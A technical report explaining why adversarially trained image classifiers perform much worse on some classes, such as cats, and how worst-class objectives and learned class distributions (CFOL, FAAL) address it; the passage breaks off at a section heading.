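# Training classifiers for their worst class or group with a learned adversarial distribution

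## Why average accuracy hides weak classes

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labeling a photograph "cat" or "ship". Developers usually measure its quality by the share of test examples it gets right. This averages over the classes, so a classifier can score well while failing on most examples of one class. Worst-class training methods focus on the weakest class instead of the average. In the variant with a learned adversarial distribution, a second algorithm adjusts a weight for each class throughout training, raising the weights of classes on which the classifier currently does badly. The same method applies to groups of examples that cut across the classes.

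Much of this work grew out of research on adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make a classifier fail. The standard defence against these attacks leaves the classifier far less accurate on some classes than on others, even when the training data has the same number of examples of each class.

### Training on averages and training on attacks

For an image $x$, a neural network with parameters $\theta$ outputs a probability for each class and predicts the most probable class. The loss $\ell(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly that output fits the correct label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to $y$. Average training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the mean loss over the training examples. If ten classes have equally many examples, each has a tenth of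 the weight in the mean, so a drop in loss on an easy class lowers the mean as much as an equal drop on a hard one.

A network produced by average training can classify ordinary photographs very well, yet its accuracy can fall sharply when an attacker alters them. In the most common experiment, the attacker can change every pixel slightly. A pixel's red, green and blue values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. In symbols, the perturbation $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the limit and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on images perturbed by a stated attack.

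Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it in 2017, fits the network to the perturbed images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right)$$

The inner maximum replaces each image with its most damaging version within the limit, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on those versions. The expectation averages over examples, so the objective takes the worst case over pixels but the average over classes. Worst-class training changes how classes are averaged by adding another maximum, over class distributions.

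Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with an attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from $\delta = 0$ or a random point, works out in which direction each pixel value would have to move to raise the loss, takes a small step of fixed size $\alpha$ in that direction, and cuts the result back to the permitted range:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\left(\delta + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y))\right)$$

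*Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) uses the common settings. It generates training images with seven steps of 2/255 and tests with a stronger 20-step version.

The CW attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, replaces cross-entropy with a margin, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The attack succeeds when the margin is positive. Several methods for worst-class training use this margin to measure how weak a class is.

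AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and Square Attack works without gradients by testing changes to square patches of the image. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, describes the ensemble as widely accepted and free of parameters to tune. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB because it posed no threat to the models under test. Any attack can miss a perturbation that would have worked, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the share of images that are safe within the perturbation limit.

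TRADES, a 2019 alternative to Madry's objective, separates two ways of failing. A network can get an image wrong without any perturbation, or it can get the image right while the image lies so close to the decision boundary that an attacker can push it across. TRADES therefore adds a clean loss and a stability term,

$$\ell(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\right),$$

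where $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the output probabilities, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities move under attack, and $\beta$ sets how much that movement counts against clean accuracy. This too is an average over examples.

### How far the weakest class falls behind

Pethick and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of equal size. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, it classified 51% of the test images correctly, but its accuracy was 23% on the weakest class and 74% on the best. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, average accuracy was 28% and accuracy on the weakest class was 0%. There were similar gaps on STL10, with 37% on average and 6% on the weakest class, and on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, with 23% and 0%.

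Taking the minimum of many noisy accuracies tends to make the weakest class look worse than it is, but test-set noise is too small to explain the 28-point gap between average and minimum on CIFAR-10. Each class there has 1,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so a score of zero is compatible with a true accuracy of two or three per cent, but not with one near 28%. The randomness of training matters more. Over three runs with different random seeds, Pethick and colleagues report a mean of 20.7% for the weakest CIFAR-10 class with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, against 0.3 points for the average. The figure of 23% is therefore imprecise, but this variation is also far too small to explain the gap.

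If anything, PGD understates the gap between average and weakest-class accuracy. When Pethick and colleagues used AutoAttack, a stronger attack, on CIFAR-10, the average accuracy of average training with attacks fell from 51% to 46%, while its accuracy on the weakest class fell from 23% to 13%.

Several groups had noticed the disparity by 2021. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found it regardless of data set, architecture, optimiser or learning schedule, and adversarial training seemed to make it worse. In a later workshop paper, *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers*, the same group trained a ResNet56 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and got clean accuracies from 86.2% on the worst class to 96.9% on the best. After adversarial training, clean accuracies ranged from 51.9% to 94.0%, a gap of more than 40 points,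 and accuracies under a 10-step PGD attack ranged from 16.3% to 65.8%. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) built a variant of the PGD attack that exploits the differences between classes.

The name that stuck comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, who called the problem one of "robust fairness". The term refers to classes such as cat and car, and has no necessary connection with demographic fairness. Their comparison of the two hardest and the two easiest CIFAR-10 classes shows how unevenly the costs and benefits of adversarial training fall:

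| Class | Clean error, average training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

Before adversarial training, the robust error was 100% in all four classes. Afterwards, the model correctly classified 66% of cars under attack but only 17% of cats. Clean accuracy also fell by 23.5 points for cats, compared with 4.3 for cars. Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes hard classes harder. This is clearly true in percentage points but less clear in proportion, because clean error roughly tripled for both cats and cars. Perhaps adversarial training multiplies every class's errors by a similar factor, and the hard classes had more errors to begin with. Xu and colleagues raise a version of this concern, that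 the wider gap might only reflect lower average accuracy, and they built a theoretical model to address it.

### Where the disparity comes from

Any explanation has to account for why the cat class repeatedly has the lowest accuracy and why the gap is so much wider after adversarial training.

Pethick and colleagues think the data makes robust accuracy uneven across classes. They attacked a network trained only on unperturbed images, using perturbations of various sizes, and found that its robust accuracy already varied by class. Since the network had no adversarial training, they infer that the unevenness is "an inherent feature of the dataset". Xu and colleagues, however, found that an ordinary network has a robust error of 100% on every class. Both findings can hold if the disparity appears at small perturbations and disappears at 8/255, where an undefended network's robust accuracy is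 zero for every class.

A toy example in *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) shows how an ordinary network can have a weak class that clean accuracy doesn't reveal. A classifier separates three classes of points in a plane about equally well, but one class sits much closer to a decision boundary than the others. A small perturbation therefore moves many points of that class across the boundary, but hardly any points of the other classes.

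Benz and colleagues found that on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, different architectures produce very similar patterns of strong and weak classes, both with and without adversarial training. The pattern therefore probably comes from the photographs rather than from any one network's architecture.

In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that their adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached a robust accuracy of 71.9% on ships but 21.2% on cats. They argue that some classes are closer in meaning than others, so an attacker has less distance to cover between them. As evidence, they present a two-dimensional map of an ordinarily trained network's internal representations, in which cats lie near dogs, birds and deer and far from cars and trucks. They also counted which wrong class each attacked image ended up in. The attack could push an image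 towards any wrong class, but the errors were concentrated among cat, dog, bird, deer and frog.

The map is weaker evidence than the error counts because its projection technique distorts large distances, as Zhi and colleagues concede in a footnote. The error counts nearly restate the problem, since attackers turning cats into dogs means little more than that the two are easy to confuse under attack. But the map comes from a network without adversarial training and the counts from a network with it, and the two agree on the animals, which is some evidence that these classes were close before adversarial training. An experiment by Tian and colleagues supports the same explanation and is harder to explain otherwise. They retrained a network with a different weight on class 5 (dog, in the usual CIFAR-10 numbering), and its accuracy on class 3 (cat) improved. If a class were weak purely because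 of its own photographs, there would be little reason for its neighbour's weight to matter. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* also attributes the disparity "at least partially" to classes with similar features.

Closeness explains which classes have low accuracy, but it does not by itself explain why training against attacks should widen the gap on clean images. The model of Xu and colleagues is the most explicit account of that effect. It has two classes of equal size, with examples normally distributed around the centres $\theta = (\eta, \dots, \eta)$ and $-\theta$, where $\theta$ is a point, not a set of parameters. The standard deviation of class "+1" is $K > 1$ times that of class "−1". The straight boundary with the fewest errors overall lies nearer to the compact class, which reduces errors in the wide class, but the wide class still has the higher error.

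Suppose an attacker can now move every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon < \eta$. The attacker's best move is always straight towards the other class. For the classifier, this is equivalent to moving both centres closer to the origin, from $\eta$ to $\eta - \epsilon$, without changing the spreads. The best boundary is then further from the compact, easy class and closer to the wide, hard one. So on clean data the robust classifier makes fewer errors than before on the easy class and more on the hard class.

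The paper's illustration uses two classes with centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), variances of 2 and 1, and $\epsilon = 0.5$. These values give a clean error that falls from about 0.76% to 0.50% on the compact class and rises from 1.12% to 1.48% on the wide class. The gap between the classes more than doubles, but the average error rises only from 0.94% to 0.99%, so an average can, at least in principle, hide a class that is getting worse.

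It is unclear how much of this carries over to a deep network trained on photographs. The model has only two classes and a linear boundary, and it equates difficulty with spread, whereas the evidence on cats and dogs concerns how close the classes are. It also predicts that the easy class gains clean accuracy from adversarial training, but in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Xu and colleagues, the clean error on cars rose from 1.8% to 6.1%. Some other effect, common to all classes, must also be lowering accuracy. The model is best taken as a proof that minimising average robust error can sacrifice a hard class for an easy one, which is plausibly part of what happens in practice.

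Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, attribute the problem to adversarial training itself. They explicitly assume that the perturbations induce an unknown shift in the distribution over classes, which causes the network to overfit. In support, they argue that the problem is absent without adversarial training and that methods which reweight the classes alleviate it, as one would expect if a shift between classes were the cause.

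Neither step is convincing. Without any adversarial training, the ResNet56 of Benz and colleagues had a clean error of 13.8% on its worst class and 3.1% on its best, and Pethick and colleagues found uneven robustness in a network of the same kind. The success of reweighting doesn't show which theory is right, because extra weight on a hard class should help regardless of why the class is hard. It is also unclear what the shift consists of, since a perturbed cat keeps its label and the class proportions stay the same. Any theory should also account for the fact that difficulty on clean images does not seem to fully explain a class's vulnerability to attack. In the adversarially trained network of Zhang and colleagues, cats had the lowest accuracy on both clean and attacked images, but deer lost the most accuracy between the two.

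On balance, the evidence suggests that both the images and the training objective contribute. The images largely determine which classes are weak, because some classes are closer to others, and minimising the average loss then does little to improve those classes once attacks make every class harder. This dispute matters less for the methods in the rest of this report, because all sides agree that the average is the wrong thing to minimise if the goal is to improve the weakest class. It does affect how much improvement to expect, since if cats and dogs overlap within 8/255, no choice of weights will raise accuracy on cats to the level of cars.

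### Robust accuracy in 2026

The averages above are well out of date. As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was 73.71%. The model is a very large WideResNet-94-16 with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained it with an extra 300 million synthetic images for a 2024 paper on scaling laws for adversarial robustness. On the same leaderboard, Madry's original model has 44.04% and the original TRADES model has 53.08%. The ResNet-18 of Pethick and colleagues had 46% under AutoAttack.

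The second-place entry shows that AutoAttack can miss weaknesses. MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, so Bunzel lists it as the most robust model. An attack adapted to the modification reduced its score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it by the lower score.

Progress on the leaderboard seems to have stopped for now. Bunzel's July 2026 count includes 98 models on this track, none later than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked the Bartoldson network first in June 2026. It is hard to tell from the entries whether the field has hit a limit or researchers have lost interest in submitting.

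RobustBench publishes only averages, which don't show whether the strongest models still have weak classes. An average of 73.71% over ten equal classes could mean 73.71% on every class, or about 82% on nine and zero on the tenth. The closest recent evidence is in *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), which breaks down the robustness of 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench by class. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of them and dog in the other four. These models defend against perturbations limited in total (Euclidean) size rather than in the change to each pixel, so they don't include the current leaders at 8/255. *GF-Score* also measures robustness differently, using the network's confidence on synthetic images rather than attacks to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the perturbation needed to change a prediction.

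Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models tend to be more uneven, as measured by the gap between the best and worst class. But that gap is necessarily small when all of a model's scores are near zero. Their table also includes a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the mean, and it shows the opposite trend. It is 0.105 to 0.142 for the five models with the highest overall scores and 0.192 to 0.327 for the five with the lowest. The weakest class in each of the top five also scores several times higher than the weakest class in any of the bottom five. Better models have therefore improved on weak classes such as cats without closing the gap to the best class.

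Pethick and colleagues found similar results at 8/255 when they tested two larger networks from other researchers with 20-step PGD. An adversarially trained network averaged 54.9% accuracy and 25.9% on its weakest class, while a TRADES network averaged 56.9% and 28.1%. Both did better than the ResNet-18 on both measures, but their weakest classes were still about 29 points below their averages, compared with 28 for the ResNet-18. Three networks from before 2023 are weak evidence about a model that reaches 74%, but they give no reason to expect that a higher average alone closes the gap.

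## Writing the worst-class objective

Grouping the examples by class shows how the classes enter Madry's objective. The class risk of class $y$ is the expected loss on examples of that class when each has its most damaging perturbation:

$$L_y(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

If class $y$ makes up a share $\pi_y$ of the data, Madry's objective is the weighted sum $\sum_y \pi_y L_y(\theta)$. The worst-class objective replaces the sum with a maximum over the $k$ classes:

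$$\min_\theta \; \max_{y \in \{1,\dots,k\}} L_y(\theta)$$

Lowering the risk of any class other than the worst does not change the objective. According to Zhi and colleagues, Pethick and colleagues proposed this formula in class focused online learning (CFOL), and Li and Liu proposed it in parallel in worst-class adversarial training (WAT).

Which class counts as the worst depends on the loss. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the class risk is one minus the robust accuracy, and minimising the largest class risk maximises worst-class accuracy. Pethick and colleagues use this loss in their theory. But its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so networks usually train on cross-entropy, under which a different class can be the worst. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.45 on every image of the first class. Its accuracy on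 that class is 0%, and its mean cross-entropy is 0.80. On the second class, its loss is close to 0 for nine images in ten and 10 for the tenth, which it confidently misclassifies. The second class is then the worst by cross-entropy, with a mean of 1.0, even though its accuracy is 90%. Zhang and colleagues think cross-entropy represents the differences between classes poorly, so they compute their class weights from the CW margin instead.

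### From the worst class to the worst distribution

A maximum over classes is awkward to train on. If cats and dogs have almost the same risk, a tiny change in $\theta$ can switch the worst class from one to the other, and the examples that matter for training switch with it. The usual solution is to let an adversary choose a class distribution $q$, which is a list of non-negative weights that sum to one:

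$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q \in \Delta_k} \; \sum_{y=1}^{k} q_y L_y(\theta)$$

The simplex $\Delta_k$ is the set of all class distributions. It is a line segment for two classes and a triangle for three, and each corner is the distribution with all its weight on one class.

For every $\theta$, the maximum over distributions equals the maximum over classes. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so $\sum_y q_y L_y(\theta) \le \max_y L_y(\theta)$ for every $q$, and the adversary can reach this limit by putting all the weight on the worst class. Geometrically, the weighted risk is linear in $q$, so it always has a maximum at a corner of the simplex. If two classes tie for worst, any mixture of the two also reaches the maximum. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, made this argument for weights on single examples, and Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and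 Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, make it for groups.

Pethick and colleagues write this step as an inequality and call it a relaxation, but the two sides are always equal. The right-hand side is a maximum over all distributions, including the one that puts all its weight on the worst class, and they note that this distribution gives equality. The new problem is therefore equivalent to the old one, not just an upper bound on it.

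The distribution therefore doesn't change which model is best. It helps because the adversary can shift weight between classes gradually, and because the objective is linear in $q$ however complicated the network is, so standard algorithms for repeated games apply. It is also possible to train without a distribution. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) takes each step on an example from whichever group currently has the highest loss, and proves that the average of the resulting models converges to a solution if the loss is convex.

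### Why the attack step stays the same

Writing out the class risk gives the full objective, which Zhang and colleagues describe as min-max-max:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q \in \Delta_k} \; \sum_{y=1}^{k} q_y \, \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Two adversaries now work against the model, one choosing the class distribution and the other the perturbations. The perturbation that raises an image's loss the most is the best choice under every class distribution, because each perturbation affects only its own example's loss and no class has a negative weight. For example, raising the loss on a cat image raises the total loss if cats have positive weight and leaves it unchanged if they have zero weight. If cats had a negative weight, raising their loss would lower the total, and the argument would fail.

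The best class distribution does depend on the perturbations, since it depends on the class risks under attack. A training step can therefore compute the perturbations before the class weights. In fairness-aware adversarial learning (FAAL), the method of Zhang and colleagues, PGD perturbs the images in a batch, a solver computes class weights from the results, and gradient descent updates the network on the weighted loss. Only the solver is new, so developers can keep their existing attack code. With equal weights, the procedure is ordinary adversarial training.

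The argument requires both adversaries to maximise the same loss and the attack to find the true maximum. FAAL doesn't meet the first condition, since it attacks with cross-entropy and sets the weights with the CW margin. Zhang and colleagues present this as flexibility, because it lets them combine their weights with any min-max form of adversarial training. PGD isn't guaranteed to find the true maximum. If it is less effective on one class, the measured risk of that class will be too low, and the adversary will give the class too little weight.

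### The attacker behind the objective

In this objective, the attacker chooses which class to attack, then perturbs a random image of that class. In Madry's, the attacker only perturbs images drawn in their usual class proportions. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-18 described earlier, always choosing the weakest class raises the attacker's success rate from 49% to 77%.

Zhi and colleagues argue that skilled attackers can find the vulnerable classes and target them. Pethick and colleagues give the example of a street-sign recogniser that has 99% average accuracy but never recognises a stop sign. An attacker who wanted to cause a crash would tamper with stop signs rather than random signs.

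The objective can be useful even if no attacker chooses the class. The largest class risk is an upper bound on the expected loss under any mix of classes, so the bound holds even when the class frequencies at deployment are unknown or change over time. But it requires the distribution of images within each class to stay the same, so it no longer applies if the cats at deployment look different from the cats in training.

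### Three models and two classes

Suppose that training could produce only three models, with the following losses on two classes of equal size:

| Model | Loss on class 1 | Loss on class 2 | Average | Largest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Average training picks A, which has the lowest average loss. The worst-class objective picks B, which lowers the loss on class 2 from 0.50 to 0.34. B's loss on class 1 is three times as high as A's, but its average loss is only 0.02 higher. A developer who required equal losses would have to choose C, even though B has a lower loss than C on both classes.

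Like C, any model with equal risk on every class is no better than the worst-class solution on any class. Suppose the model's risk is $g$ on every class. The worst-class solution has the smallest possible maximum risk, so none of its classes can have a risk above $g$. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) and *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) state this result for demographic groups. They also point out that a developer who must have equality can start from the minimax solution and deliberately worsen the groups that are better off. Doing this to B would give a loss of 0.34 on both classes, which is still better than C.

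Abernethy and colleagues link equality to a long-standing objection in law and ethics against "leveling down", or making some people worse off without helping anyone else. The same objection applies to robust fairness if researchers measure it by the gap between the best and worst class, since the gap also shrinks when the best class gets worse.

The plain maximum also has a weakness, because it depends only on the worst class's loss. A fourth model with a loss of 0.34 on both classes would tie with B, although B has a lower loss on class 1 and the same loss on class 2. Martinez and colleagues rule out such models by requiring the solution to be Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other available model is at least as good for every class and better for at least one. Diana and colleagues set a ceiling $\gamma$ on the largest group error and minimise the overall error among the models within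 it. In the example, a ceiling of 0.34 gives B and a ceiling of 0.50 gives A.

There is a good case for adding one refinement or the other, since neither has to hurt the worst class if $\gamma$ is as low as the models allow. Neural networks will rarely have exactly the same worst-class loss, but two networks can easily have worst-class losses that are too close to tell apart and still differ a lot on the other classes. Martinez and colleagues developed their criterion for groups such as sexes or ethnicities, but their classifier doesn't need to know an example's group at test time, so they apply the same method to classes.

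### Why not fix the weights in advance?

A simpler idea is to keep the average but count class 2 more heavily. If class 1 has weight $w$ and class 2 has weight $1-w$, the weighted loss is $0.50 - 0.40w$ for A and $0.34 - 0.04w$ for B. These are equal at $w = 0.16/0.36 \approx 0.444$. A has the lower loss above that value, and B has the lower loss below it. C's weighted loss is always 0.40, which is higher than B's for every $w$. Equal weights therefore lead to A, but raising class 2's weight to 0.6 is enough to get B.

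The value 0.444 depends on the losses of the finished models, which nobody knows before training. If A had a loss of 0.44 on class 2 instead of 0.50, the tie would move to $w = 0.333$. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would then lead to A, even though B would still have the better worst class. A data set with ten classes also has nine weights to set rather than one. Tian and colleagues reweighted a class by hand, and Pethick and colleagues describe their method as automating the search for weights.

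More data doesn't make up for the wrong class weights, as Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020) show for two classes, 0 and 1, in *Class-Weighted Classification*. If the weights are $q_0$ and $q_1$, the best classifier predicts class 1 whenever its probability exceeds $q_0/(q_0+q_1)$. That threshold is 1/2 for equal weights and 2/3 if class 0 counts double. If class 0 should count double, a classifier trained with equal weights therefore makes the wrong choice on every input whose probability of class 1 lies between 1/2 and 2/3. The effect is small if few inputs fall in that range. Because the right weights are often unclear, the paper minimises the worst case over a set of weightings.

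Sometimes no fixed weights select the model with the best worst class. Martinez and colleagues show that if the set of models and the risks are both convex, every Pareto-efficient model minimises the weighted risk for some choice of weights. Without convexity this can fail. Suppose the models are A, a mirror image of A with losses of 0.50 and 0.10, and a third model with losses of 0.34 on both classes. The third has the lowest worst-class loss, but it never minimises the weighted loss, because under any weights either A or its mirror image scores 0.30 or less. A learned distribution could fail here too, by swinging between A and its mirror image. Diana and colleagues avoid this by allowing a random choice between models, since tossing a coin between A and its mirror image gives an expected loss of 0.30 on both classes. Martinez and colleagues argue that neural networks satisfy their convexity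 condition, because a large enough network can represent the average of any two others.

### Hard classes and wrong labels

Pethick and colleagues motivate their method with a problem in which one class is much harder than the others. In average training, only a small share of the examples come from that class, so concentrating on it should speed up progress. Abernethy and colleagues use almost the same scenario as an objection. If one group has a high loss under every possible model, training will optimise for that group alone and neglect the others. Which of them is right depends on whether further training would lower the hard group's loss, which can't be determined just from the fact that its loss is currently high.

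For classes, the objection needs restating, because no class has a high loss under every model. A network that always predicts "cat" gets every cat right, with or without an attack. The irreducible loss comes from overlap between classes. If attacked cats and attacked dogs can't be told apart, a network can gain accuracy on cats only by labelling more dogs as cats. Minimising the worst-class loss leads the network to make that trade until it does as badly on dogs as on cats. Meanwhile, the loss on ships can rise a long way before it affects the objective.

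Wrong labels cause a similar problem. Suppose that 30% of the images labelled "cat" actually show ships, and that nothing distinguishes them from the images labelled "ship". A network that recognises every image correctly has a zero-one risk of 0.30 on the cat class and 0 on the ship class. A network that classifies 23% of all ship images as cats has a risk of about 0.23 on both. The second network does better on the worst-class objective, even though it is worse at recognising ships and no better at recognising cats.

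The objective therefore suits tasks in which every class matters, the labels are reliable and the weak classes can still improve. It is a poor choice if one class consists largely of ambiguous or mislabelled images, or if errors on that class do little harm.

To account for noise that differs between distributions, Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, subtract from each risk the lowest risk that any available model achieves on that distribution. They call the excess regret, and minimise its largest value across distributions. In their example, one distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under squared loss, the only available predictions are 0.3, with risks of 0.04 and 0.29, and 0.6, with risks of 0.25 and 0.26. Minimising the worst risk selects 0.6, because the second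 distribution has a high risk whatever the prediction. Minimising the worst regret selects 0.3, whose largest regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

They concede that minimising regret can also lead to a poor choice. In another of their examples, two models have nearly equal risks of about 0.5 on one distribution, but risks of 0.9 and 0.4 on the other. Minimising regret selects the model with the 0.9 risk because it is very slightly better on the first distribution.

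For classes, subtracting the best achievable risk doesn't change the worst-case objective. The best achievable risk on any single class is zero, because a network can always predict that class. Regret is convex in $q$, so its maximum over mixtures of classes is also reached at a corner of the simplex, which is a single class. The subtraction can change the objective for groups that contain several classes, because no constant prediction is correct for every example in such a group.

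Abernethy and colleagues' remedy does work for classes. They suggest mixing each group's data with a proportion $p$ of data from the whole population. The objective then becomes $(1-p)$ times the largest risk plus $p$ times the average risk, so every class always affects it. In the three-model example, B remains the best choice until $p$ exceeds about 0.89. Zhang and colleagues, who consider the full simplex too pessimistic, instead keep the class distribution close to uniform.

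### The maximum over single examples

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler take the maximum over individual training examples rather than classes. They are concerned with rare kinds of example, because a low average loss can hide errors on these just as it hides a weak class. Their example is a face detector that has to reject a watermelon with an oval outline and eye-like features. They argue that common examples already rule out most bad models, so a handful of rare ones can be enough to choose between the remaining models, provided that training fits them.

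In their face detection experiment, this approach reached zero training error after 30 passes over the data, while average training still had an error of 0.13% after 14,000 passes. Its error on new images was 0.14%, compared with 0.35% for average training. But they had first removed every image that an earlier network of the same design misclassified, so the data had no obvious outliers and the network could fit them perfectly. They say a single outlier can make the solution meaningless, and suggest either training on a random subsample small enough to miss the outliers or letting the optimiser discount a limited number of examples.

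Class risks are much less fragile, because each one averages over many images. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so one wrong label shifts its zero-one risk by at most 0.0002. In Pethick and colleagues' adversarial training experiments on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the weakest class was 23.5% with average training, 23.7% with the maximum over single examples, and 32.0% with the maximum over classes. Weakest-class accuracy varies by a few points between training runs, so the gain from the maximum over examples is negligible, but the gain from the maximum over classes is probably real. One likely reason the maximum over examples helps so little is that hard examples occur in every class, so giving them more weight doesn't favour the weakest class much. Its adversary also has to learn tens of thousands of weights instead of ten.

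## Sampling classes from a learned distribution

Class focused online learning (CFOL), the method of Pethick and colleagues, picks each training image by first drawing a class from a distribution that it learns during training, then drawing an image of that class. Ordinary adversarial training instead goes through the training set in random order, so about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images it uses are cats. With CFOL, if the network misclassifies attacked images of cats more often than those of cars, the distribution shifts towards cats and the network trains on more of them.

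### One training step

CFOL keeps a score $w_y$ for each of the $k$ classes. The scores all start at zero, which makes the first distribution uniform. Each training step then has seven parts:

1. Draw a class $y^t$ from the current sampling distribution $p^t$.
2. Draw an image uniformly from the training images of that class.
3. Attack the image with PGD.
4. Update the network on the perturbed image.
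5. Estimate the loss of every class. For the sampled class, the estimate $\tilde L_y^t$ is the loss on the attacked image divided by $p_y^t$. For every other class it is zero.
6. Update the scores and turn them into a learned distribution $q$:
$$w_y^{t+1} = w_y^t + \eta \tilde L_y^t, \qquad q_y^{t+1} = \frac{e^{w_y^{t+1}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{w_j^{t+1}}}$$
7. Mix the learned distribution with the uniform one to get the next sampling distribution:
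$$p_y^{t+1} = \frac{\gamma}{k} + (1-\gamma)\, q_y^{t+1}$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the distribution changes, and the mixing parameter $\gamma$ controls how close it stays to uniform. Pethick and colleagues use $\gamma = 1/2$ in most experiments, so half of the training images come from classes drawn uniformly and half from classes drawn from $q$.

Parts 3 and 4 are ordinary adversarial training, and the other five take little compute. The network already computes a softmax over $k$ classes for every image, and CFOL adds one more softmax of the same size. In practice, each step uses a batch of 128 images, and the class of each image is drawn independently.

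The network can train on cross-entropy as usual, but in the paper's code listing, the scores depend only on whether the network misclassified the attacked image, so the loss in part 5 is 0 or 1. Using errors for the scores helps because the class with the highest cross-entropy isn't always the one with the lowest accuracy.

### Why Hedge needs the whole data set

The update in part 6 comes from Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997 for choosing repeatedly from a fixed list of options. Hedge gives each option a weight that grows or shrinks exponentially with its past results. It does almost as well as the best single option in hindsight, even if an opponent picks the results. The shortfall is called regret. (This is a different quantity from the regret of Agarwal and Zhang.)

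In CFOL, the adversary's options are the classes and its payoff is the network's loss. Suppose that over all of training, the average loss under the adversary's distribution is 0.50 per step and the adversary's average regret is 0.02 per step. Then no class can have had an average loss above 0.52, because the adversary's regret for not always choosing that class would have been more than 0.02 per step. Training the network to do well against a low-regret adversary therefore limits the loss on every class, and the paper's convergence theorem is based on this.

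Hedge is a full-information algorithm, meaning it requires the loss of every option after every step. Here the losses are the class risks $\hat L_1(\theta^t), \dots, \hat L_k(\theta^t)$ on the training set. Computing them exactly would take a PGD attack on each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the results would be out of date as soon as the network changed. An ordinary epoch makes about 390 network updates with the same number of attacks.

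A single batch isn't a full substitute. Under uniform sampling, a batch of 128 images has an average of about 13 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only about 1.3 on CIFAR-100, where about 28 of the 100 classes are missing from an average batch.

Exp3, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, solves the same problem when the player sees only the loss of the option it chose. This setting is called the multi-armed bandit problem. Exp3 keeps Hedge's exponential weights but estimates the losses the player doesn't see. CFOL is essentially Exp3 run alongside adversarial training, with the classes as the options.

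### Dividing by the sampling probability

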